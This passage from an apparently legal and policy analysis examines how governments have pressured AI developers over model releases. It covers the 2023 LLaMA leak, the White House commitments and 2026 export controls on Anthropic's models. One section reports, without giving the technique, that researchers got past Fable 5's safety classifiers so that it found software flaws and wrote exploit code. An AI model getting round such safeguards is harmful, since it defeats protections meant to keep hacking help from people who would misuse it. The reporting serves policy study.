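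In the bird flu case, officials had to persuade two laboratories and two journals. The field of cryptography in 1980 was nearly as small. The most capable open-weight models also come from a fairly small number of developers, because training them is expensive, so an official could contact all the American ones quickly. Foreign developers would be harder to influence. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, but he had American funding and wanted to publish in an American journal, while a Chinese laboratory can post its own weights without American funding or an American publisher.

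Shared funders also gave scientists a reason to cooperate before anyone threatened them. Adleman could refuse the NSA's money only because another agency was willing to fund him. A university group that trains models with federal grants is in a position much like Adleman's. A company financed by investors is closer to Gilmore's position, or to Xerox's if it also sells to the government.

Journals made it easier for scientists to accept delay. Scientists need journals for recognition and already expect to wait months for peer review, so a security review can run at the same time. An AI developer, by contrast, can upload weights the day it finishes testing them. Model hosts are the nearest equivalent to journals, but they do not normally review each file before it appears, and a developer can use another site. A company also has more to lose from delay, because its model may soon be out of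 date.

An open-weight developer can publish a paper and offer the model through its own service while keeping the weights private, at least for a while. Fouchier had no similar option, because other scientists could not use his flu results without the details. The developer would keep much of the credit and perhaps some revenue, although people who need to change the model or run it themselves would lose out. An official might therefore have more success asking a company for a temporary closed release than asking it to shelve its model.

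Officials also need to know which releases to object to. Wallerstein thought the cryptography review worked partly because the NSA understood the subject, used it every day and rarely found a problem. He warned that other fields lacked these conditions. Developers would probably tolerate reviewers who objected to two models in 46 and gave good reasons, but they would have less patience if reviewers delayed many releases or could not explain their objections.

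Even the NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and thought this more likely as new researchers entered the field. The problem would be worse for open weights, because one developer that published a comparable model would make all the others' restraint ineffective.

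## The 2023 voluntary commitments and the senators' letter on LLaMA

The events around Meta's LLaMA models in 2023 and 2024 concern open weights directly, unlike the encryption and bird flu disputes. Two senators questioned Meta after the weights of the first LLaMA leaked, and the White House then obtained safety promises from Meta and its rivals. Neither the senators nor the White House publicly asked Meta to stop publishing weights, and the company later published much stronger models.

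### The leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. The four versions had between 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported, and did not post them publicly.

In early March, someone posted a download link for LLaMA on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta could not stop the copying by asking one website to delete the file. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page for the model on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

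Meta had tried to limit LLaMA's release by giving the weights only to approved researchers. But each researcher received a complete copy, so a single leaked copy was enough to make the model public.

### What the senators asked

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 6 June they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Their letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) contained nine questions for Meta to answer by 15 June. The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risk of a leak, how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to limit the damage. In two questions that came close to advice about future releases, they asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers instead of sending them the weights, and whether it had rules for deciding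 that a model should not be public at all.

Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that open models help outsiders find flaws and can stop a few companies from dominating the field. They did not ask Meta to withdraw LLaMA, which would have been impossible, or to keep its next model closed. But they clearly disapproved of what Meta had done. They complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note from someone pretending to be the reader's son and asking for money. They also asked Meta "what changes it plans to make after this matter", which assumed that it would make some.

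The senators pointed out that Meta was "under a Federal Trade Commission consent decree and other scrutiny". The commission enforces consumer protection law, and the decree was a settlement over Meta's handling of users' data. A cautious lawyer might have read the remark as a veiled threat that an unsatisfactory answer would bring more trouble. It also had an innocent explanation, since the letter's last two questions asked whether Meta trained its models on its users' data. The senators did not threaten to involve the commission or connect the decree to any future release.

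Blumenthal and Hawley also had little power to punish Meta themselves. They could hold hearings, propose bills and seek subpoenas, but they could not fine the company or block a model. In May 2023, a month before their letter, the Ninth Circuit found that a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren criticising Amazon for promoting a book about COVID-19 was probably not coercive, partly because a single senator could not penalise Amazon on her own. Blumenthal and Hawley had more influence over legislation than an ordinary senator, but a court would probably have treated their letter the same way.

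Hawley's legislative plans were a more serious concern for open developers. The day after the letter, his office's *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* proposed requiring a licence for companies working on generative AI models. A licensing law could have ended open releases of some models. But Congress would have had to pass it, and legislators are free to propose laws that companies dislike. In that respect his proposal resembles Admiral Inman's warnings to cryptographers.

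Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened the open-source AI community. Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. On 18 July, six weeks after the letter, it released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, and this time offered the weights to businesses as well as researchers.

Meta described Llama 2's safety training and testing in much more detail than it had for the first LLaMA, whose thin documentation the senators had criticised. Their letter may have encouraged this, but Meta also had a commercial reason, because businesses would not want to build products on a model that readily helped with fraud.

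### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023, three days after Llama 2 came out, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, and Apple joined in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues recount in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies made eight promises, on subjects ranging from safety testing to labelling AI-generated images.

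In the third promise of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to invest in security "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". They would store the weights securely, give access only to people whose jobs required it and watch for employees who might steal them. The purpose was to reduce "the risk of unsanctioned release", meaning theft and leaks. A company that chooses to publish its weights has sanctioned their release, and published weights are no longer unreleased, so Meta could sign without giving up open publication.

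Even the promise to prevent leaks might not have covered the LLaMA leak. It limited access to people whose jobs required it, which fits employees better than outside researchers. The commitments on particular models also applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the document gave GPT-4 as an example of a model already at that frontier. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered this explicit focus on frontier models notable. LLaMA and Llama 2 were both weaker than GPT-4, so those commitments would not have covered either model.

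The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applied the September signers' promises to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best one. Stability AI, which published open models, therefore took on duties for each new flagship, even one far less powerful than GPT-4, whereas the July wording gave Meta duties only for a model more powerful than any other in the industry.

For a model within scope, an open developer had to arrange internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. It also had to publish a report on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The testing could delay a release. But no company promised to hold back a model that did badly, and the text set no level of danger above which weights should stay private.

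### Whether anyone enforced the promises

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", according to the White House (2023). But an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The government created no process for checking compliance and set no penalty for breaking a promise. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise might count as deception, but the commission is not known to have used that power to enforce the 2023 commitments.

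Wang and colleagues later did some of the checking themselves by dividing the eight commitments into 30 tests and looking for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had passed them. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies, including Meta, scored zero.

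A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and describing them in detail could help thieves. The score is even less informative about Meta, which had already publicly released the weights of its main models.

The high scores are also hard to interpret. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a company could score well without having changed anything at the White House's request.

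Researchers found public evidence that only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared non-public information with the government. Both had agreements allowing the federal AI Safety Institute to test their models, which gave officials a documented way to examine some leading closed models. The researchers found no similar arrangement for Meta's open models.

### Llama 3.1 and the advice to monitor

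Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. The largest version had 405 billion parameters, almost six times as many as the largest Llama 2, and Meta presented it as a rival to the best closed models. Whether the 2023 commitments covered it depends on what "current industry frontier" meant. Llama 3.1 may have been powerful enough if the phrase referred to the frontier of July 2023, but probably not if the frontier moved as companies released better models. In either case, Meta was free to publish the weights.

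A week later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, advised the president against restricting open weights for now. Biden had ordered the study in October 2023. The agency received 332 public comments, including the First Amendment warnings from the Center for Democracy and Technology and its allies.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government monitor open models, set thresholds for particular risks and consider acting if a model crossed one.

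An appendix gives an example in which someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to build a weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions. The government would then consider limiting access to either that class of models or the materials. The agency offered this only as an illustration, but it shows that restricting weights might not always be the best response to a dangerous model.

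NTIA acknowledged that monitoring has a weakness. Restrictions work best before any open model has a dangerous ability, but the evidence for them may appear only after someone has released such a model. The agency hoped to use closed models as an early warning. If open models usually catch up with closed ones after a certain time, officials could use that interval to prepare. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". But it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

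Meta's models showed how quickly a fixed threshold could become outdated. Under Biden's order, a model of concern had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, among other criteria. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, was too small to meet that definition, but it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

The agency left open the option of restricting some future models. It mentioned staged releases, outright bans and orders for hosting sites to exclude certain weights, but did not detail what existing law would allow. Orders to hosting sites would not have stopped every release, since Mistral, a French developer, had already published a model through BitTorrent, the system that spread the leaked LLaMA.

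This advice had no legal force, but it would have made private pressure harder to justify. An official who urged Meta to withhold a comparable model that autumn would have had to explain why the government's published advice did not apply, perhaps by citing new evidence about that model. O'Brien (2024) stressed in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* that the conclusion was only "for now".

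### The charge of censorship

In December 2024 the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee charged that the Biden administration's contacts with AI companies were attempts at censorship. The commitments give this charge some support. Companies promised to test for "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination" and to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias, both of which could affect how a chatbot discusses politics. They made these promises to an administration that was preparing to regulate them. The July document described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". A company might have feared that refusing to sign would bring stricter rules.

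The best argument against coercion is that the administration attached no known penalty to refusing. Apple waited a year to sign, and there is no known evidence that the administration punished it for the delay. Any new law would have applied to companies whether or not they had signed, whereas Vullo allegedly offered Lloyd's leniency for dropping particular customers. The promises about bias were general and did not require companies to suppress any particular output. Companies also had their own reasons to join, such as good publicity and the chance to influence later rules.

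This reply is persuasive about the public commitments, but it cannot rule out private threats. If officials made such threats, calling the commitments voluntary would not protect those officials under *Vullo*.

The charge is more about pressure over model outputs than about open weights, which the commitments left companies free to publish. A Democratic senator and a Republican senator made the best-known official criticism of an open release in this period.

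### What became of the commitments

The companies intended their promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not undo the commitments. The following month, OpenAI (2025) still reported investments to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" in an update on its voluntary commitments for a summit in Paris. The commitments' text leaves unclear whether a state law could end the promises or only a federal one. This matters little in practice to open developers, because the promises never restricted publication and nobody enforced them.

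Federal policy became friendlier to open models, which the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged. In August 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* contrasted Meta and Nvidia with closed developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The 2023 commitments are a poor explanation for a company's decision to stop publishing its weights. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but withheld those of GPT-3 in 2020, three years before it made the commitments. A company may want to charge for access, avoid helping competitors or keep control over how people use its model. The senators' letter mentioned that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to Meta's commercial success, and a company that publishes for that reason may stop if its commercial interests change.

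Evidence of government influence would be stronger if a company cancelled a planned open release soon after an official objected, especially if it kept publishing similar models that officials had not objected to. Internal messages could show whether the objection changed the decision. A public statement about safety would be weaker evidence, because the company might be sincere without having heard from the government, or might prefer to describe a business decision as a responsible one.

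## The Anthropic export order and the GPT-5.6 delay of June 2026

Companies that declined the 2023 commitments faced no known penalty. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic restrict two models. Within two weeks, it asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Nobody has published the request, so arguments about whether it was a threat rely largely on what had just happened to Anthropic. All three models were closed, so anything these events suggest about open weights is an inference.

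### The executive order of 2 June

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to a small group including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic then proposed adding roughly 70 organisations. The White House opposed the plan, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The government had no published process for raising such objections at the time.

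President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing. A developer that took part could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, Trump had dropped a plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies relative to Chinese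 ones.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The section's wording includes publication as well as release, so it also covers open weights.

This disclaimer offers developers less protection than it seems to. It limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 prevents developers from suing to enforce the order and preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports under the 2018 act. Commerce could therefore require a licence for two of Anthropic's models ten days later without breaking the order's terms. The R Street Institute calls this the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but it does not make the licence requirement illegal.

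### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to cybersecurity partners in the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

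At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Such a letter tells an individual company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce regularly sends them to chip companies, usually about specific customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to two of its models, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users'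 nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that night.

The two sides disagree about what led to the letter, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, says the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. It called the episode a misunderstanding and did not mention an earlier request.

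Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not given the letter the formal review they would give a licence application, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic has published more evidence about how serious the jailbreak was than the government, which has not released its assessment. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same attack demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others can repeat the test.

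### How Anthropic got its models back

Commerce relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to listed organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. A source cited in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) said the list had more than 100 companies and institutions. The administration did not explain how it chose them. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day.

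In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. When the controls ended, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government. It would give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary standard for the industry.

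No public evidence shows that Commerce demanded these commitments in return for lifting the controls. Anthropic had tested models with the government for nearly two years and said some of the commitments reflected that work. But it made the commitments after losing its best products for more than two weeks and while preparing to go public. The letter gave officials bargaining power even though its legal basis was doubtful.

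### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that Lutnick applied it to people of every foreign nationality and never identified a military-intelligence use. The second provision, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It better fits the letter's broad scope, but still applies only if Anthropic was exporting something.

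Under the regulations, a company exports an item by sending or taking it out of the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export." A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer. The weights stay on the company's servers, and the user never sees them.

The Commerce Department's past statements make it hard to call this a release. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

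The government might answer that access can amount to release because a rival could use distillation to copy the model, but that possibility probably shouldn't make every conversation with a chatbot a controlled release. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which engineers can sometimes do with a lot of work. The regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export.

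Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of the model's answers are themselves exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled, so an answer that explained how to build one might need a licence. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without naming any category of answer. To defend that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak for a narrower restriction to work, which was the main factual dispute. Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, evidently because its members doubted that existing law covered it.

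Commerce could not have solved the problem with its list of controlled items, because the Biden-era entry for model weights controlled exports of weights and would not have covered customers who never received any. The Harvard essay gives a different reason, that the Trump administration had rescinded the entry, but GAO had found in May 2026 that the rule containing it was still legally in effect.

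The letter's legal basis was probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, and weakest for the company's customers. This is awkward for the government because, as Rozenshtein observes, a control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users but might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built its litigation software on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington, DC. It asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the 2018 act.

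Legion also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind many American sanctions. Congress amended that law to stop presidents from using it to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion argues that the order restricted such materials. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a model's answers, but Lutnick relied on the 2018 act, which has no such exception.

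As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known ruling, settlement or dismissal in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government could now argue that the judge has nothing left to stop. Courts sometimes let such a case continue if the government could easily repeat what it did. Legion would have a reasonable argument that it could, because Commerce imposed the controls with a single letter and has not disowned the legal theory behind it.

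Legion had a much easier case for standing than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*. Anthropic announced that it had shut off Fable 5 because of the order, so Legion did not have to guess at the company's motives. The government could reply that it had restricted only foreigners and that Anthropic chose to cut off Americans too, but that reply is weak because Anthropic had no reliable way to separate the two groups at short notice.

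Anthropic had more at stake than Legion and better evidence, but it negotiated with Commerce instead of suing. That probably restored access faster than a lawsuit would have, but it also meant the government lifted the controls before any known court ruling on them.

### The request to OpenAI

On Wednesday 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of conversations with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Stan describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a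 launch in advance.

OpenAI launched the limited preview on 26 June and said publicly that it was doing so at the government's request, after showing officials its plans and the model's capabilities. Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to make the model available to everyone that day. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

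On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The delay to the wider release had therefore lasted about 12 days.

CNBC, citing sources, reported on 17 July that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the organisations on their early-access lists. Anthropic's list was Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's similar programme was called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the companies had previously chosen these organisations themselves. Quartz (2026) adds that a new government clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would make the decisions.

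The White House called participation voluntary, and an official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases. The denial may be accurate in that no law required OpenAI to wait for an answer. But it is hard to reconcile with Altman's description of officials approving customers one by one, unless OpenAI had agreed to give them that role.

### The case that the request was a threat

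To win under *Vullo*, OpenAI would first have to show that it could reasonably have understood the request as a threat. Its best evidence is the earlier dispute with Anthropic. By Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, Anthropic refused, and Commerce then imposed controls that took its two best models off the market. Sacks meant this as a defence of the order, but other companies could infer from it what might happen if they refused a similar request. Whether his account is true matters less than whether OpenAI had heard and believed it. If it had, the request could have come across as a threat even if officials never mentioned Anthropic.

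OpenAI also knew about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In February and March, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California later called the record supporting these actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The two offices that approached OpenAI cannot impose export controls themselves, but a court might give this limited weight. Executive Order 14409 has the national cyber director and the president's science adviser help design the testing framework along with the Commerce Secretary, so OpenAI had good reason to think that the people making the request could speak to the people who had sent the letter.

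Kessler later came close to making the threat explicit. At a hearing in July, a congressman asked him how the government could get the next company to cooperate with a voluntary system. According to S&P Global, he answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread if its developer bypassed the process in the June order, and that companies were now aware of this. OpenAI had agreed by then, so his answer cannot show what the company believed in June. It would be much stronger evidence in the case of a developer that received a request after the hearing.

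### The case that it was lawful cooperation

No public evidence shows that anyone mentioned an export licence, a contract or a penalty to OpenAI. The company had chosen to show officials the model before launch, and it described their request as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. The officials cited cybersecurity, which was within their normal responsibilities, as the reason for the request.

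A cautious company might have started with a limited preview anyway. Anthropic had done so with Mythos in April, without any known request. OpenAI could have had its own reasons to agree, such as wanting to influence the testing framework while officials were still writing it. Altman's complaints suggest that OpenAI would have preferred a full launch, but they don't show that he feared punishment for refusing. He criticised the administration in public while it was still deciding when GPT-5.6 could be released more widely. By comparison, Lloyd's board minutes recorded that Vullo's investigation had changed the company's view of the risk.

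The government could also argue that warning a company about a lawful export control is legitimate advice, which *Bantam Books* allows. This would be a good argument if the legal basis for controlling access to hosted models were sound, but that basis is doubtful, and no letter covered GPT-5.6. Officials would do better to maintain that they never raised export controls.

If OpenAI had sued, it would have had a reasonable chance, on the public evidence, of surviving a motion to dismiss on the question of coercion. The White House made its request days after Anthropic reportedly refused one and lost its products, so OpenAI could reasonably have seen the request as a warning. Winning at trial would have been harder without messages or testimony connecting the request to the Anthropic order.

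OpenAI would also have had to show that the officials meant to suppress speech. The officials wanted to keep a hacking tool from certain users, and courts have not settled whether a model's outputs are speech or whether users have a right to receive them. The customer lists might help OpenAI prove intent. If officials had given access to friendly companies and denied it to critics, their security explanation would look much weaker, but there is no public evidence that they did.

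OpenAI was unlikely to sue in any case, because it got its general release within two weeks and will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

### The "de facto licensing" argument

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. In his view, officials now decide what standards a frontier model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but he thinks the combination does. He also argues that the export order made a voluntary framework "voluntary" only in name.

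The secrecy of the framework supports part of this argument. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it, so only the companies that officials chose to consult know its terms. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it requires secure storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them, and several officials take part in the review instead of a single office. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not released it in October. A developer that was not consulted cannot tell whether its model is covered or what would satisfy the reviewers.

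This leaves officials with the kind of broad discretion that the Ninth Circuit panel rejected in *Bernstein*. But Bernstein risked prosecution if he posted his code without a licence, whereas a company that ignores the 2026 framework breaks no law. The framework amounts to a licensing system only if the government would punish companies that refuse to take part. Kessler's testimony suggests it would. So does Anthropic's experience, if Sacks described it correctly. But Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and Commerce might not treat another company as harshly.

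Other critics suspect that the export order was retaliation against Anthropic. The R Street Institute notes that the same jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5, yet Commerce placed no controls on OpenAI. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The request to OpenAI complicates this theory because it suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general. It fits better with Conner's claim that the administration wanted control over all the leading developers.

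The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary system has gaps if major developers decline to take part. An occasional order against one company could close some of those gaps by making the others reluctant to refuse, but without rules that Congress or the courts could examine. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

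Conner also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. There is no evidence they have done this. If they did, a company would have a much stronger First Amendment claim than OpenAI had in June, because the demand would target the content of the model's answers rather than its ability to break into networks.

Even the critics accept that the government may sometimes need to stop a release. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, including open-weight ones, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair, transparent process set by statute.

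### Whether a letter could stop an open release

An export letter about weights would avoid the main legal weakness of the June order. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. A developer that sends unpublished weights to a partner in Germany has exported something under almost any reading of the rules. Commerce could therefore send an American developer a letter requiring a licence for that transfer, or for letting a foreign employee handle the files.

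It is much less clear that Commerce could use such a letter to stop the developer from posting the weights publicly. The weights are unpublished and subject to the rules before the upload, so Commerce could argue that the upload itself sends them to foreigners and needs a licence. The developer would answer that section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published technology and makes no exception for model weights. The developer has the better argument under the current text, because otherwise the exclusion would protect only people who repeat what someone else has already published.

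The Harvard essay's suggestion that section 734.7 might also have exempted Anthropic seems doubtful. Many people used Fable 5, but Anthropic, unlike an open-weight developer, never gave them the model or let them pass it on.

Commerce might try to avoid the exclusion by relying directly on its power to impose interim controls, since the exclusion is in a regulation, not in the 2018 act. It would then have to explain why a private letter to one company could override a published rule. The developer could also make a more direct prior-restraint objection than Anthropic could, since Commerce would be forbidding the act of publication. That objection would still depend on a court accepting that the First Amendment protects weights.

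A legally weak letter could still stop a release. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of receiving an order it considered unjustified, because defying it risked criminal and civil penalties. An open-weight developer would face the same choice, but if it published the weights and later lost in court, it could not undo the violation.

To work against an open model, a letter to the developer would also have to come before release. Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, when Anthropic could still switch it off. By then, people would already have had copies of an open model, and publishing the weights would have taken them outside the export rules. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints.

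Anthropic's solution would not have worked for open weights either. The company satisfied the government by adding a better classifier, which runs on its own systems and checks what users ask for. People who download a model can run it without the developer's classifier and can train away the safeguards in the weights themselves. If officials objected to an open release because users could get around its safeguards, the developer could not make a comparable fix. It could delay publication, remove the dangerous ability before release, or keep the model closed.

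The developer of an open-weight model could also run a limited preview by sending the weights to selected partners first, as Meta did with LLaMA in 2023, but any one of them could leak the weights. OpenAI could avoid that risk in its GPT-5.6 preview by letting partners use the model without giving them a copy.

Officials would also have to explain what they gained by stopping the American release. Anthropic found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5, and Moonshot is known for publishing its models' weights.

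An informal request like the one to OpenAI would be easier to use against an open release, because officials can ask for a delay without having to define what counts as an export. The developer would know what had happened to Anthropic and might not want to test in court whether Commerce could restrict weights in the same way. The administration is not publicly known to have made such a request to an open-weight developer in 2026, and in August it exempted open models from its testing framework.

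## The August 2026 exemption for open-weight models

On 4 August 2026, Trump administration officials told leading AI companies that the voluntary framework for testing models before release would not cover open-weight models. Unlike the June interventions, this decision concerned open weights directly. It followed weeks of debate inside the administration over whether to restrict Chinese open models. The decision left American developers free to publish weights without a government test.

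### The AI Action Plan and the halted draft rules

The administration had favoured open models since July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that start-ups can build on open models without depending on a supplier, that businesses can use them without sending sensitive data to another company, and that academics need weights for rigorous experiments. It adds that open models could become global standards in business and research, which gives them "geostrategic value". The plan mainly supports American open models, and it tells government researchers to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

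The plan calls the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". This statement gives developers no legal right, but an official who privately pressed an American company to withhold weights would contradict the president's published policy.

In the same summer, the Commerce Department circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The draft relied on the department's powers to secure domestic supply chains. During 2025 officials also considered:

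- putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist
- publishing a security advisory that would discourage American companies from using Chinese models
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these efforts. This account relies on unnamed sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios. If it is accurate, the draft rules would have limited the use of foreign models in the United States, but nothing in it suggests that they would have stopped American developers from publishing their own models.

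### Kimi K3 and the return of the restrictions

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which by independent measures was within one generation of the leading American models. It published the weights on 27 July (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). By then Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused the company of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable.

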